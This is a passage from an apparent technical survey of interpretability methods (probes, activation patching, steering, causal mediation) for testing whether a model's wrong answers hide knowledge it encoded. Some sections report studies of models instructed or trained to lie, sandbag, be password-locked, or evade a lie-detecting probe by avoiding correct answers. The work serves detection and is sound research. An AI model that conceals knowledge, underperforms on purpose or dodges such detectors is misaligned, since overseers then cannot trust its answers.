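Suppose the margins for two valid conclusions are 4.0 and 3.3, and for two invalid ones 2.5 and 1.8. All four are above zero, so the model answers YES every time, although it favours YES less strongly when the conclusion is invalid. Moving the threshold from zero to 2.93, the value the researchers' method produced, would make all four answers correct. In the experiment, the new threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81% on logical structures that were not used to choose it. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect. It moved the average margin close to zero, largely preserved their ranking and raised accuracy to about 82%.

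This is a miscalibrated readout. The model's estimate of validity is visible in its output probabilities, but a constant preference for YES outweighs it. To conceal invalid conclusions, a model would have to treat them differently from valid ones, for example by raising the score for YES only when it had computed that the conclusion was invalid. Here, applying the same correction to every problem recovers most of the information. The model already had this preference before it was trained to follow instructions, so it did not acquire the preference by learning to please users.

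If this model then explained why an invalid conclusion followed, its explanation could still be a rationalization. The omitted cause would be the model's preference for YES, not its estimate of validity, which made no difference to the answer.

### Output probabilities as a standard control

Villuri and colleagues use the comparison between probe and margin to distinguish three explanations for uninformative answers:

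| AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Miscalibration: a new threshold should repair the answers |
| Near 0.5 | High | Concealment: the information does not reach the choice between the answers |
| Low | Low | Nothing further to decode |

"Concealment" here describes where information gets lost and implies no motive. The researchers found a little of it. The probe beat the margin by 0.076 in the smallest model, but by only 0.010 and 0.008 in the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The difference was larger, at 0.118, when the smallest model had to work out where an ant would end up after two or three moves on a grid. For longer paths, both measures were close to guessing. The candidate positions gave no clue by themselves, so a probe could not succeed by detecting odd-sounding wrong answers, as it partly could with the logic problems.

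Anyone who claims that a model has unreported knowledge should therefore run this comparison. They should record the model's scores for all the possible answers, measure how well those scores rank the same test examples, and fit a threshold on separate examples. Only the probe's advantage over these scores is evidence of knowledge that the output doesn't reveal. For the traffic-light model, this means checking whether the probability of "green" falls when the light is red. If it falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the model still answers "green", but the colour can already be inferred from its output probabilities.

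An AUROC far below 0.5 is also informative. When Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with the letters B and A, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one arrangement. The margin ranked the conclusions almost perfectly in reverse, apparently because the model mixed up the letters. A model that consistently lied would produce the same pattern, so reversed scores alone can't distinguish lying from confusion.

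Longer answers need a similar check of the visible text. When the models wrote their own conclusions, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. The models often failed by writing fragments, which a reader can see without a probe.

The study covers only small models and artificial problems, and it includes no experiments that change activations. In Azaria and Mitchell's experiment, correcting the threshold did not fix OPT's answers, so miscalibration does not explain every gap between probe and output.

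### A concealed-information test

If a question has only two possible answers, a probe can find the correct one by reading a lying model's output and reversing it. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, reports a probe that scored 0.985 in this way. Its score fell to chance when it was trained on honest answers and tested on concealed ones. Dingeto therefore used multiple-choice questions, where knowing that one option is wrong doesn't identify the right one.

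The design comes from forensic psychology. In a concealed information test, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger physical response to it. Dingeto looked for such a response in a model's activations. For questions that the model answers correctly under normal conditions, he took the activation at the last token of each option and computed the average difference between the correct option and the wrong ones:

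$$w = \text{average over questions of } \big(x_{\text{correct}} - \bar{x}_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

On a new question, the option with the largest product $x_j \cdot w$ counts as the one the model recognises. If the options for the traffic light were red, amber, green and unlit, with products of 2.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2, then "red" would count as the option the model recognised, even if the model answered "green".

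The table shows how often the method picked the correct option in several conditions. The baseline is its result on questions the model could not answer, and guessing would give 0.25.

| Condition | Recognition | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models instructed to answer wrongly | 0.70–0.87 | 0.28–0.40 |
| Model trained to answer wrongly unless the prompt contains a trigger | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Model trained to imitate a weaker one | 0.63 | 0.34 |
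| Another team's model that needs a password to answer well | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Another team's model, altered by a method called circuit-breaking | 0.90 | about 0.30 |
| Model after training to remove the knowledge | 0.39 | 0.35 |

The paper's summary gives a range of 0.85 to 0.93 for concealment, which leaves out the weaker results in the first and third rows. The contrast with the last row is still large. Recognition was 0.85 before this training, which is known as *unlearning*. A model that won't give an answer and one that can't may produce the same wrong output, but here the activations distinguish them. Unlearning did not always work this well. In one case it targeted only cybersecurity, but recognition also fell in biology and chemistry. In another model, recognition fell only partially.

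Dingeto compared the method with detectors that use only the model's outputs. On the password-locked model, the internal method separated concealed answers from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.89, against 0.85 for outputs alone. On the circuit-broken model, the two performed almost equally. Combining them gave the best result on both models. The internal method's advantage was greater when a model gave its false answers confidently. Output-based detection fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the internal method stayed near 0.95. These comparisons test how well each method detects concealment. A test closer to Villuri and colleagues' control would measure how often the output probabilities identify the correct option among those the model rejected.

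To test whether the recognition signal affects the model's answers, Dingeto added $w$ to the activations at a wrong option. Gemma 2 9B then chose that option with probability 0.189, compared with 0.005 for random directions of the same size. So the direction can affect answers, but Dingeto could not show that it is necessary. The effect is also what one would expect from a model that uses recognition to answer correctly. A model that uses recognition to avoid correct answers should become less likely to choose an option when adding $w$ makes it register as correct, and the experiment does not show this.

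The method also failed against a model that Dingeto trained to evade it. Recognition fell to the baseline, but the model answered only 11% of the questions correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing. It must still have used its knowledge of the correct answers to avoid them, so its behaviour gave better evidence of hidden knowledge than the probe did.

### Features that predict and features that drive answers

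Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a truth probe into components to test which ones affect what a model says. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true. A probe on layer 20 still separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separately trained network that approximates each activation $h$ as a sum of learned directions $d_i$, called features, only some of which are active at a time:

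$$h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i, \qquad w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of a feature and $w$ contains the probe's weights. The second formula divides the probe's score among the features. The researchers ranked the 16,384 features by how closely they matched the probe, and again by how strongly small changes in them affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features.

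They then removed groups of features from the activation and counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. But removing the probe-only features disturbed the probe's score about five times as much as removing the shared ones. A feature can therefore contribute a lot to a probe's score and little to the model's answer.

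In a test on 800 statements, removing these features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the changed answers were not more honest. If the model had been using the features to identify the truth and then contradict it, removing them should have made its answers more accurate. The features seem instead to have pushed the model towards the word "True".

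The same figures raise doubt about whether the model was lying. Before the features were removed, it answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements and was right 40% of the time. A model that fully followed an instruction to lie would have got every answer wrong. Part of this model's behaviour may have been a bias towards one word, as in the model that always said YES.

Tiwari and colleagues studied one model and one layer in detail. When they tried the method on another probe, which detects cheating in code, the autoencoder preserved only 26% of the probe's signal, so they could not use the autoencoder to explain that probe.

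### What would justify the word "lie"

For internal evidence to justify calling a statement a lie, it has to establish that the model represented the statement as false, that this representation helped produce the statement, and that the model aimed to mislead. The studies from 2022 to 2024 provide evidence only for the first, and Levinstein and Herrmann's objection weakens even that. The 2026 studies compare as follows:

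| Study | Representation of falsity | Its use in producing the statement | Aim to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villuri and colleagues | Validity is decodable, even from the output | None: the answer was always YES | No evidence |
| Dingeto | The correct option is decodable | The signal can change answers, but the steering test did not show it producing false ones | Supplied by instructions or training |
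| Tiwari and colleagues | Truth is decodable | Some features change answers, but do not make them more honest | Supplied by instructions |

Role-play complicates the first requirement. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues had three models answer as characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested eight published probes on 8,916 of these answers, and many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods reliably. A probe might track what is true, what the character believes, or something that merely correlates with truth in its training data.

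To meet the second requirement, the researcher would have to find the reversal that Dingeto's experiment did not demonstrate. If the traffic-light model is made to represent the light as green, it should become less likely to answer "green" when it is lying and more likely to when it is honest. Finding these opposite effects would be much stronger evidence than a high probe score.

None of the three studies measures an aim to mislead inside the model. Research on lie detection usually includes that aim in the definition of its labels. In *Liars' Bench*, a dataset that *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses, a reply counts as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. A probe that predicts this label may have detected only the instruction.

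Detecting falsehood would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, showed that some models reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false. If the traffic-light model answered only that the cars ahead were moving, its answer could be true and still lead the user to think the light was green.

### From instructed lies to unprompted ones

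Researchers use instructed lies because they can produce thousands of them with known labels. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested how well the results transfer by training 13 models to behave in some hidden way and deny it when asked. One kind of model assumed that the user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denied having any information about the user's gender.

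Cooney and colleagues had to check that these models represented their denials as false. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might say it automatically. In seven existing families of models trained to lie, they found little evidence of beliefs that contradicted the lies. For their own models, they kept only responses whose chain of thought mentioned the hidden fact, and tested some of the models on new tasks where that fact mattered.

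They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly passed, for which guessing gives 0.5:

| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Output probabilities on unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The first probe's AUROC on trained lies was still 0.75, so part of its failure was again a badly placed threshold. Training was also not the only problem, because the first and third detectors still did badly when the researchers used a prompt to produce the same denials about gender. They had learned to recognise some instructed lies but not others. The second detector did well on the prompted denials, so training the model to lie probably did make detection harder for that one.

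A separate language model that read the chain of thought did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained lies. The researchers had selected those cases because the chain of thought revealed the hidden fact, which gave this detector an advantage.

A detector's success on instructed lies is therefore weak evidence that it would recognise a lie nobody asked for. Even the trained lies are an imperfect substitute, because a model that began to lie for some other reason might represent its lies differently. Cooney and colleagues gave a model written instructions, collected its responses and trained it to respond the same way without the instructions.

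## What changing a model's internals can establish

A probe reads a model's activations without changing them, so its score can't show whether the model used what the probe found. To test that, researchers change an activation during a run and compare the output with that of an ordinary run. This helps test the two causal claims, that something the explanation leaves out caused the answer (claim 2) and that the stated reasons did not (claim 4).

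### Removing information

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses the properties that probes can find in it. They trained a linear probe for a property and then deleted the direction it relied on from every activation. If $w$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new activation is

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

Other directions usually carry some of the same information, so Elazar and colleagues trained a new probe on the changed activations, deleted its direction too, and repeated this until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. BERT then had to predict words from what was left. In the main experiment, BERT could see the words it had to predict, and it got 94% of them right before any removal. For comparison, the researchers deleted the same number of random directions.

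| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Guessing (%) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion (%) | After random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
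| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could identify phrase boundaries well above chance, but deleting this information from BERT did not reduce its accuracy. Deleting basic part-of-speech information reduced accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 for deleting random directions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of deletion. Six properties are a small sample for a correlation, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that a property can be decodable without affecting the output.

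The drop to 7.1% makes the result for grammatical relations look much stronger than it is. A BERT activation has 768 numbers, so deleting 738 directions destroys almost everything in it, and deleting 738 random directions did nearly as much damage. In another control, the researchers gave the correct label back to the model and retrained its output step. Accuracy then recovered fully for the basic part of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so deleting the directions for grammatical relations had also removed other information.

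Removing certain directions can support the claim that a model relied on them, provided the removal does more damage than a matched random deletion. If the removal changes nothing, that is evidence that the output did not depend on the property at that layer.

### Copying activations between runs

*Activation patching* replaces an activation with one from another run. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains it with two prompts about landmarks. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores one activation, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place of the model's own. If the model continues with "Paris" instead of "Rome", the activation at that point in the model matters for recalling the location.

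Copying a whole activation transfers everything it contains. To transfer one feature, researchers copy only the part that lies along a chosen direction $v$ of length 1. If $a$ is the activation in the donor run and $b$ is the one in the run under study, the patched activation is

$$b' = b + (v \cdot a - v \cdot b)\,v$$

For the traffic-light model, the donor could be a run with the same photograph and question but without the user's remark about the cars. If the patch changes "green" to "red", the copied information affected the answer. Deleting the remark from the prompt would be enough to show that it mattered, but patching can also show where in the model the remark's influence passed, which is why researchers have applied patching to wrong answers about images.

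### A worked example

Suppose the activation from which a toy model computes its answer has three numbers, $(c, r, s)$. The colour $c$ is −1 for a red light and 1 for a green one. The remark $r$ is 1 if the user mentioned the moving cars and 0 otherwise. The spare number $s$ is 0 in every ordinary run. The model answers "green" if the margin

$$m = \text{logit(green)} - \text{logit(red)} = 4r + 3s - 2$$

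is above zero, and "red" otherwise.

| Light | Remark | $(c, r, s)$ | $m$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Yes | (−1, 1, 0) | 2 | green |
| Green | Yes | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | green |
| Red | No | (−1, 0, 0) | −2 | red |
| Green | No | (1, 0, 0) | −2 | red |

A probe that checks the sign of $c$ identifies the colour perfectly. The disputed answer is in the top row. Removing the colour from that row's activation gives $(0, 1, 0)$, and the margin stays at 2, so the model still answers "green". Patching in $r$ from the run without the remark gives $(-1, 0, 0)$, which lowers the margin to −2 and changes the answer to "red". The activation therefore encoded the colour, but the model did not use it, and the remark caused the answer. If the explanation mentions only a lamp, claims 2 and 3 hold. For claim 4, the researcher would also have to find the model's representation of the lower lamp, if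 it has one, and show that changing it leaves the answer at "green".

### Steering

*Steering* adds a chosen vector to an activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The researcher chooses both the direction $v$ and the strength $\alpha$. In the toy model, adding 0.6 to $r$ in a run without the remark raises the margin from −2 to 0.4, which changes the answer from "red" to "green". Adding only 0.4 leaves the answer at "red". Researchers can use the same technique to push a model towards a chosen answer before it writes any reasoning.

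A successful steering experiment shows that a direction can influence the output, but not that it did so in the disputed run. Adding 1 to the spare number $s$ also changes "red" to "green", although $s$ has never influenced an ordinary answer. Dingeto's experiment with Gemma 2 9B, which made the model more likely to choose a wrong option, has the same limitation. To support claim 2, the researcher has to start from the disputed run, show that the suspected feature was active there, and show that resetting it to the value it has when the suspected cause is absent changes the answer.

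### Direct and indirect effects

*Causal mediation analysis* divides the effect of a cause into the part that passes through some intermediate state and the part that does not. The intermediate state can be an activation, or text such as the model's own chain of thought. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, note that copying activations between runs is one way to compute the two parts.

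Let $x$ be 1 if the user makes the remark and 0 if not. Let $M(x)$ be the model's representation of the lower lamp in each case, and let $Y(x, M)$ be the margin in favour of "green". Then

$$\text{total effect} = Y(1, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0))$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0, M(0))$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = Y(0, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0))$$

The direct effect comes from a run with the remark, in which the researcher patches the lamp's representation from a run without it. The indirect effect comes from the opposite patch. Here are invented margins for two models that behave identically until someone intervenes:

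| Run | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No remark | −2 | −2 |
| Remark | 3 | 3 |
| Remark, with the lamp as represented without it | 2.5 | −1 |
| No remark, with the lamp as represented with it | −1.5 | 1.5 |

Both models have a total effect of 5. In model A the direct effect is 4.5 and the indirect effect is 0.5, so the remark led to "green" almost without involving the model's stated reason, "the lower lamp is lit". This supports claim 4. In model B the direct effect is only 1 and the indirect effect is 3.5. The remark made the model represent the lamp as lit, and this representation produced most of the shift towards "green", so model B's explanation is only incomplete, even though deleting the remark from the prompt would have the same effect on both models.

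Model B's direct and indirect effects add up to 4.5, not the total effect of 5, because the remark and the lamp's representation have more effect together than separately. Subtracting the direct effect from the total therefore does not always give the indirect effect.

### Testing a whole computation

A patch that changes an answer shows that something at the patched location affects the answer, but not how the model uses it. Researchers with a hypothesis about the whole computation can test it with *interchange interventions*, which are activation patches whose results the hypothesis predicts.

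Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which the correct answer is "yes" if two pairs of objects are both matched or both mismatched, and "no" otherwise. One hypothesis is that a network works out whether the first pair matches ($B_1$), then whether the second pair matches ($B_2$), and answers "yes" if $B_1$ equals $B_2$. A researcher can test this by taking the presumed representation of $B_2$ from a run in which the second pair was mismatched and copying it into another run. If both pairs match in the receiving run, the answer should change from "yes" to "no". If only the second pair matches in the receiving run, the answer should change from "no" to "yes".

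A model that lies about the colour of traffic lights when told to would follow the same pattern. Let $B_1$ be 1 if the operator wants an honest answer and $B_2$ be 1 if the light is green. The model answers "green" when $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal. Interchange interventions on $B_2$ could therefore test for the reversal between honest and lying models that Dingeto's experiment did not demonstrate.

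The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of patched runs in which the network gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. Geiger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that tested the hypothesis about pairs on a trained network. $B_1$ and $B_2$ corresponded to directions across many neurons, not to any set of individual neurons. *Distributed alignment search* finds such directions by gradient descent, adjusting them until patching along them has the predicted effects.

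Even perfect agreement doesn't show where in the network each variable of the hypothesis is represented, according to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026). Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that computes the final answer directly from all four objects and has no separate part for $B_2$. A researcher can still control it as if $B_2$ were there by using a complicated enough intervention, one that rewires parts of the circuit instead of just setting their values.

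### Patches that open an unused route

Claim 2 depends on an intervention that changes the answer, so the accuser has to consider whether the change has a misleading cause. Makelov and colleagues found one such cause that can arise whenever researchers search for a direction to patch.

The toy model shows how it works. Its output ignores the colour $c$, and the spare number $s$ never varies. Patching along either one from a run with a green light into a run with a red light does nothing. But suppose the researcher patches along a direction that combines them, $v = (1, 0, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, using the two runs without the remark. The red light's activation is $(-1, 0, 0)$, the green light's is $(1, 0, 0)$, and the formula for patching gives

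$$(-1, 0, 0) + \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{(1, 0, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 0, 1)$$

The margin rises from −2 to 1 and the answer changes to "green" because the patch, whose size depends on the difference in colour, also changes $s$, which affects the output. The result looks as if the model had been using the colour all along. In this example, the model answers "red" in both unpatched runs, which is a warning sign. There would be no such sign in a real model that uses the feature somewhere else.

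Makelov and colleagues demonstrated the problem in GPT-2 Small with unfinished sentences. In one example, Mary and John go shopping and John then gives a drink to someone, so the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model uses the order of the names, but had found no significant contribution from the feed-forward part of layer 8, which processes each position separately. Distributed alignment search nevertheless found a direction there that seemed to carry the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues compared it with a direction in the full activation after layer 8, which everything computed by earlier layers at that position has to pass through. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

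| What the researchers patched | Feed-forward part of layer 8 | Full activation after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that later computation ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward part, most of the effect vanished when the researchers removed the component that could not reach the output. Patching everything there slightly strengthened the correct answer. They call the direction an interpretability illusion. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing that layer's feed-forward weights with random numbers, so the existence of such a direction is weak evidence about what the original weights had learned. For the full activation, all three patches had similar effects, and the researchers regard that direction as a faithful account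 of what the model does.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test can fail a direction that really does carry the signal. They use a tiny network from the original paper that copies a number $x$ to its output through hidden units $(x, 0, x)$:

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

The signal passes through $h_3$. Copying $h_3$ from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ changes the output from 1 to 5. When Wu and colleagues remove the part of this direction that doesn't affect the output, they get only 1.8, so $h_3$ would count as an illusion too. But removing that part shortens the vector, and scaling it back to length 1 restores the output to 5. The illusory direction in the same network then also passes the test, because only one direction can affect a single output. With or without rescaling,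 the test can't distinguish $h_3$ from the illusory direction in a network this small.

Their other objections concern the experiments. The patch along the suspect direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They also show that a relative measure can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model's preference for it halves, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so a single component that removes half of the preference matters even if it takes three to change the answer.

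Makelov and colleagues also found illusory directions that changed which city GPT-2 XL names for a landmark. Wu and colleagues point out that each direction came from a search on a single pair of facts. Such a search can succeed by finding a direction that just inserts the donor's answer, and that direction would probably fail on any other fact.

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and think such directions reflect how networks represent information. An accuser doesn't need to settle that dispute, because Claim 2 concerns what produced an answer in an ordinary run, and a pathway that is active only when someone patches the model did not produce it. Both sides also want more evidence than a successful patch. Wu and colleagues ask for tests on examples not used in the search, and Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the full activation between layers and checking separately what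 role the direction plays.

### Activations the model never produces

The activation $(0, 0, 1)$ in the toy model never occurs in an ordinary run. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range. They call such a shift harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect behaviour, and "pernicious" if it activates hidden pathways. They adapted a training method to reduce the danger by keeping the changed activations closer to natural ones.

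Steering is especially prone to this problem because nothing limits its strength. If a researcher pushes the traffic-light model far enough towards "green", it may answer "green" to any question. This would show that the intervention overwhelmed the model, not that it reproduced the effect of the user's remark. Removal can cause the same problem, as deleting random directions from BERT showed. Copying from a real run is safer, but a patch that combines part of one activation with the rest of another can still create a state that no input would produce.

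Researchers can check for this by comparing the changed activations with natural ones from similar prompts, for example by their length and their distance from the nearest natural example. They can also check whether the model still answers unrelated questions normally.

### Mappings that can fit anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed that interchange interventions prove almost nothing if the researcher may use any mapping between the network and the hypothesis. They proved that for any algorithm that solves the task, some mapping lets the network pass every interchange test. The proof assumes that there are countably many possible inputs, that the network gives correct answers and is large enough to hold the hypothesised algorithm, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, and that each possible answer can be produced by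 some activation at each layer.

The last two assumptions matter most. If every photograph gives a different activation, a mapping can in principle work like a lookup table that lists the value of any variable for each photograph. If each possible answer has an activation that produces it, the mapping can translate a patched value back into an activation that gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The mapping then does the computing, much as a large probe can learn a task by itself.

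Sutter and colleagues learned the mappings with reversible neural networks. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which could not do the task. They could also match the algorithm to fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters that had never learned the task. Linear mappings, which only rotate the space of activations, came close to a perfect match only in the trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model got better at the task. But even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so some of the match may have come from the mappings themselves.

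Testing whether a mapping generalises provides a partial defence. The flexible mapping failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements any algorithm that some mapping can match to it, but they argue that a good explanation must also predict what the network will do with new inputs. Anyone who uses a learned mapping to call an explanation a rationalization should therefore test the mapping on new kinds of examples and repeat the procedure on a network with random weights.

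### When an intervention changes nothing

Claim 4 is harder to support in this way than claim 2. To show that the lower lamp had nothing to do with "green", the researcher has to change the representation of the lamp and find that the answer stays the same. Many experimental mistakes would also leave the answer unchanged.

The model may have another way to do the task. Makelov and colleagues mention a finding by McGrath and colleagues that some components normally do nothing for a task but take over when a researcher disables the usual ones. Later layers may also recover information deleted from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues deleted the basic part of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers could still find it, with accuracy about 6 to 13 points lower than normal. Their method removes only what a linear probe can read, and later layers may be able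 to use the rest.

The researcher may also have intervened in the wrong place. Wu and colleagues looked for the order of the names in GPT-2's individual attention heads at layer 8, and each head had an interchange intervention accuracy of 0%. The two most important heads together reached less than 20%, and the combined output of all the heads reached about 48%. Someone who had tested only single heads would have concluded that the layer's attention played no part. Elazar and colleagues' result for phrase boundaries also applies only to the last layer and to words BERT could see. When they hid the words, deleting the boundaries from the last layer lowered accuracy by about one point, and deleting them from some middle layers lowered it more.

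A patch can have no effect because the donor run supplies nothing new. If the lamp is equally dark in both photographs, copying its representation leaves the activation unchanged. Chen, Plaat and van Stein may have encountered a similar problem in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*. They gave two models school mathematics problems, with and without three worked examples that showed the reasoning, and copied features from the end of the prompt with examples into the run without them. This made the correct answer more probable in the model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in the one with 70 million.

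Chen and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting makes reasoning more faithful only in sufficiently large models. However, a 70-million-parameter model can solve hardly any of the problems, so its donor run probably contained no useful reasoning to copy. The positive result is also limited because the features come from the prompt, so they can't show whether the steps the model later wrote produced its answer.

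Small samples can also miss an effect. If changing the lamp's representation would alter 5% of answers, a test on 40 photographs has a 13% chance of finding no changed answers. Even if none of 100 answers changes, the true rate could be as high as 3%. Counting only changed answers can also miss an influence that is too weak to change an answer by itself, so the researcher should record the change in the margin too.

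### A checklist for claims 2 and 4

Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for research on model internals to make claims that others can refute and reproduce. For an accusation of rationalization, that means settling and reporting the following:

- A prediction written down before the experiment. It names the layer, the position, the feature, the strength of the intervention and the expected answer. For claim 2, it might say that returning the remark's representation to its value without the remark will change "green" to "red". For claim 4, it might say that representing the lower lamp as dark will leave the answer at "green".
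- A matched donor run. It should differ from the disputed run only in the feature under test, and the researcher should confirm that the feature really differs between the two.
- Matched controls. These include random directions of the same number and size, and an unrelated feature that a probe can decode equally well. If the researcher learned the direction or mapping from data, they also include new examples and a network with random weights.
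- A positive control, which is essential for claim 4. The researcher asks the same model "Is the lower lamp lit?" about the same photograph and applies the same intervention. If the answer to that question doesn't change either, the intervention has not reached the lamp's representation, and its failure to change "green" means nothing.
- The size of the effect. The report should give the share of answers that changed, the change in the margin, the number of cases and the uncertainty. For claim 2, it should also compare the effect with that of deleting the remark from the prompt. A patch that accounts for a tenth of that effect has not found the main route.
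- A check that the changed activations stay within their normal range.
- The result for the disputed answer itself. An effect that appears in 60% of similar cases may be absent from this one.

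## Image questions where the right answer is encoded and the wrong one is given

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) open *Encoded but Unused* with an example much like the invented traffic light, a picture of a red light that a model calls green. They ask whether such a model never encoded the red, or encoded it but failed to use it. Several other studies from 2026 also report that relevant information was present inside the model when it gave a wrong or invented answer.

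The models in these studies mostly gave short answers without reasons, so their wrong answers are not rationalizations. The studies provide evidence about claim 1, that the information was inside the model, and about whether that information affected the answer.

### Estimating how often the evidence was there

Veikherman and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects that people had marked in 6,074 photographs. Each question listed the possible answers, such as eleven colours. They looked for the right answer inside the model by applying the logit lens to every image patch in the marked area, at every layer. If the answer was red, a patch scored highly when "red" ranked above most of the other colour words. A small classifier, or probe, then combined the scores from all layers to predict whether the patches encoded red. A second probe checked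 whether the model had located the object, and they counted the evidence as encoded only if both probes agreed. The best combination of probes had an AUROC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

By this measure, the evidence was encoded in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Since the probe can miss evidence or report evidence that isn't there, the researchers also worked out bounds on the true share, $\mu$. They ran the probe again on the same images after two changes that should leave the right answer the same. One added noise to the object, and the other blurred everything around it. If $d$ is the share of errors in which the probe detects evidence in the original image, and $d_{\text{noise}}$ and $d_{\text{blur}}$ are the shares after each change, then

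$$1 - \frac{1-d}{1-d_{\text{noise}}} \;\le\; \mu \;\le\; \frac{d}{d_{\text{blur}}}$$

Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and the probe detects evidence in 84 of the original images, 30 of the noisy ones and 89 of those with blurred surroundings. The lower bound is $1 - 16/70 = 0.77$ and the upper bound is $84/89 = 0.94$. These invented numbers give bounds close to LLaVA's. The published lower bound is 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

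The lower bound assumes that when the model makes an error without having encoded the evidence, the probe returns "no" at least as often as it does on the noisy images, which is 70% of the time in the example. The 16 negative results then correspond to at most $16/0.7 \approx 23$ errors without encoded evidence, which leaves at least 77 with it. The upper bound needs a matching assumption about errors in which the model did encode the evidence.

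The argument for the assumption is that noise removes only some of the evidence, so the probe should find even less when there is none. But the probe might also respond to associations. It could detect "yellow" in the patches of a poorly lit banana because bananas are usually yellow, even if the model extracted no colour from that image. Noise that obscures the banana would weaken this association too, so the probe could give more false alarms on the original images than on the noisy ones. If it correctly returned "no" in only half of the cases without evidence, the 16 negative results could reflect 32 such cases, and the lower bound would fall to 68%, still a clear majority.

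The estimate also covers only the right answer. The classifier tests whether the patches support "red" strongly enough, not whether they support it more than "green". It would be useful to run it on the model's wrong answer too. If both colours often pass, the model's activations are less clear about the colour than the 84.4% figure suggests.

The result is also limited because the patch vectors don't depend on the question. In both models the image comes first, and later tokens can't affect earlier ones. The probe therefore shows what the model extracted from the photograph, but not what it worked out in order to answer. In Qwen, evidence for colour also becomes much easier to read near the last layers, where the model has few steps left to use it.

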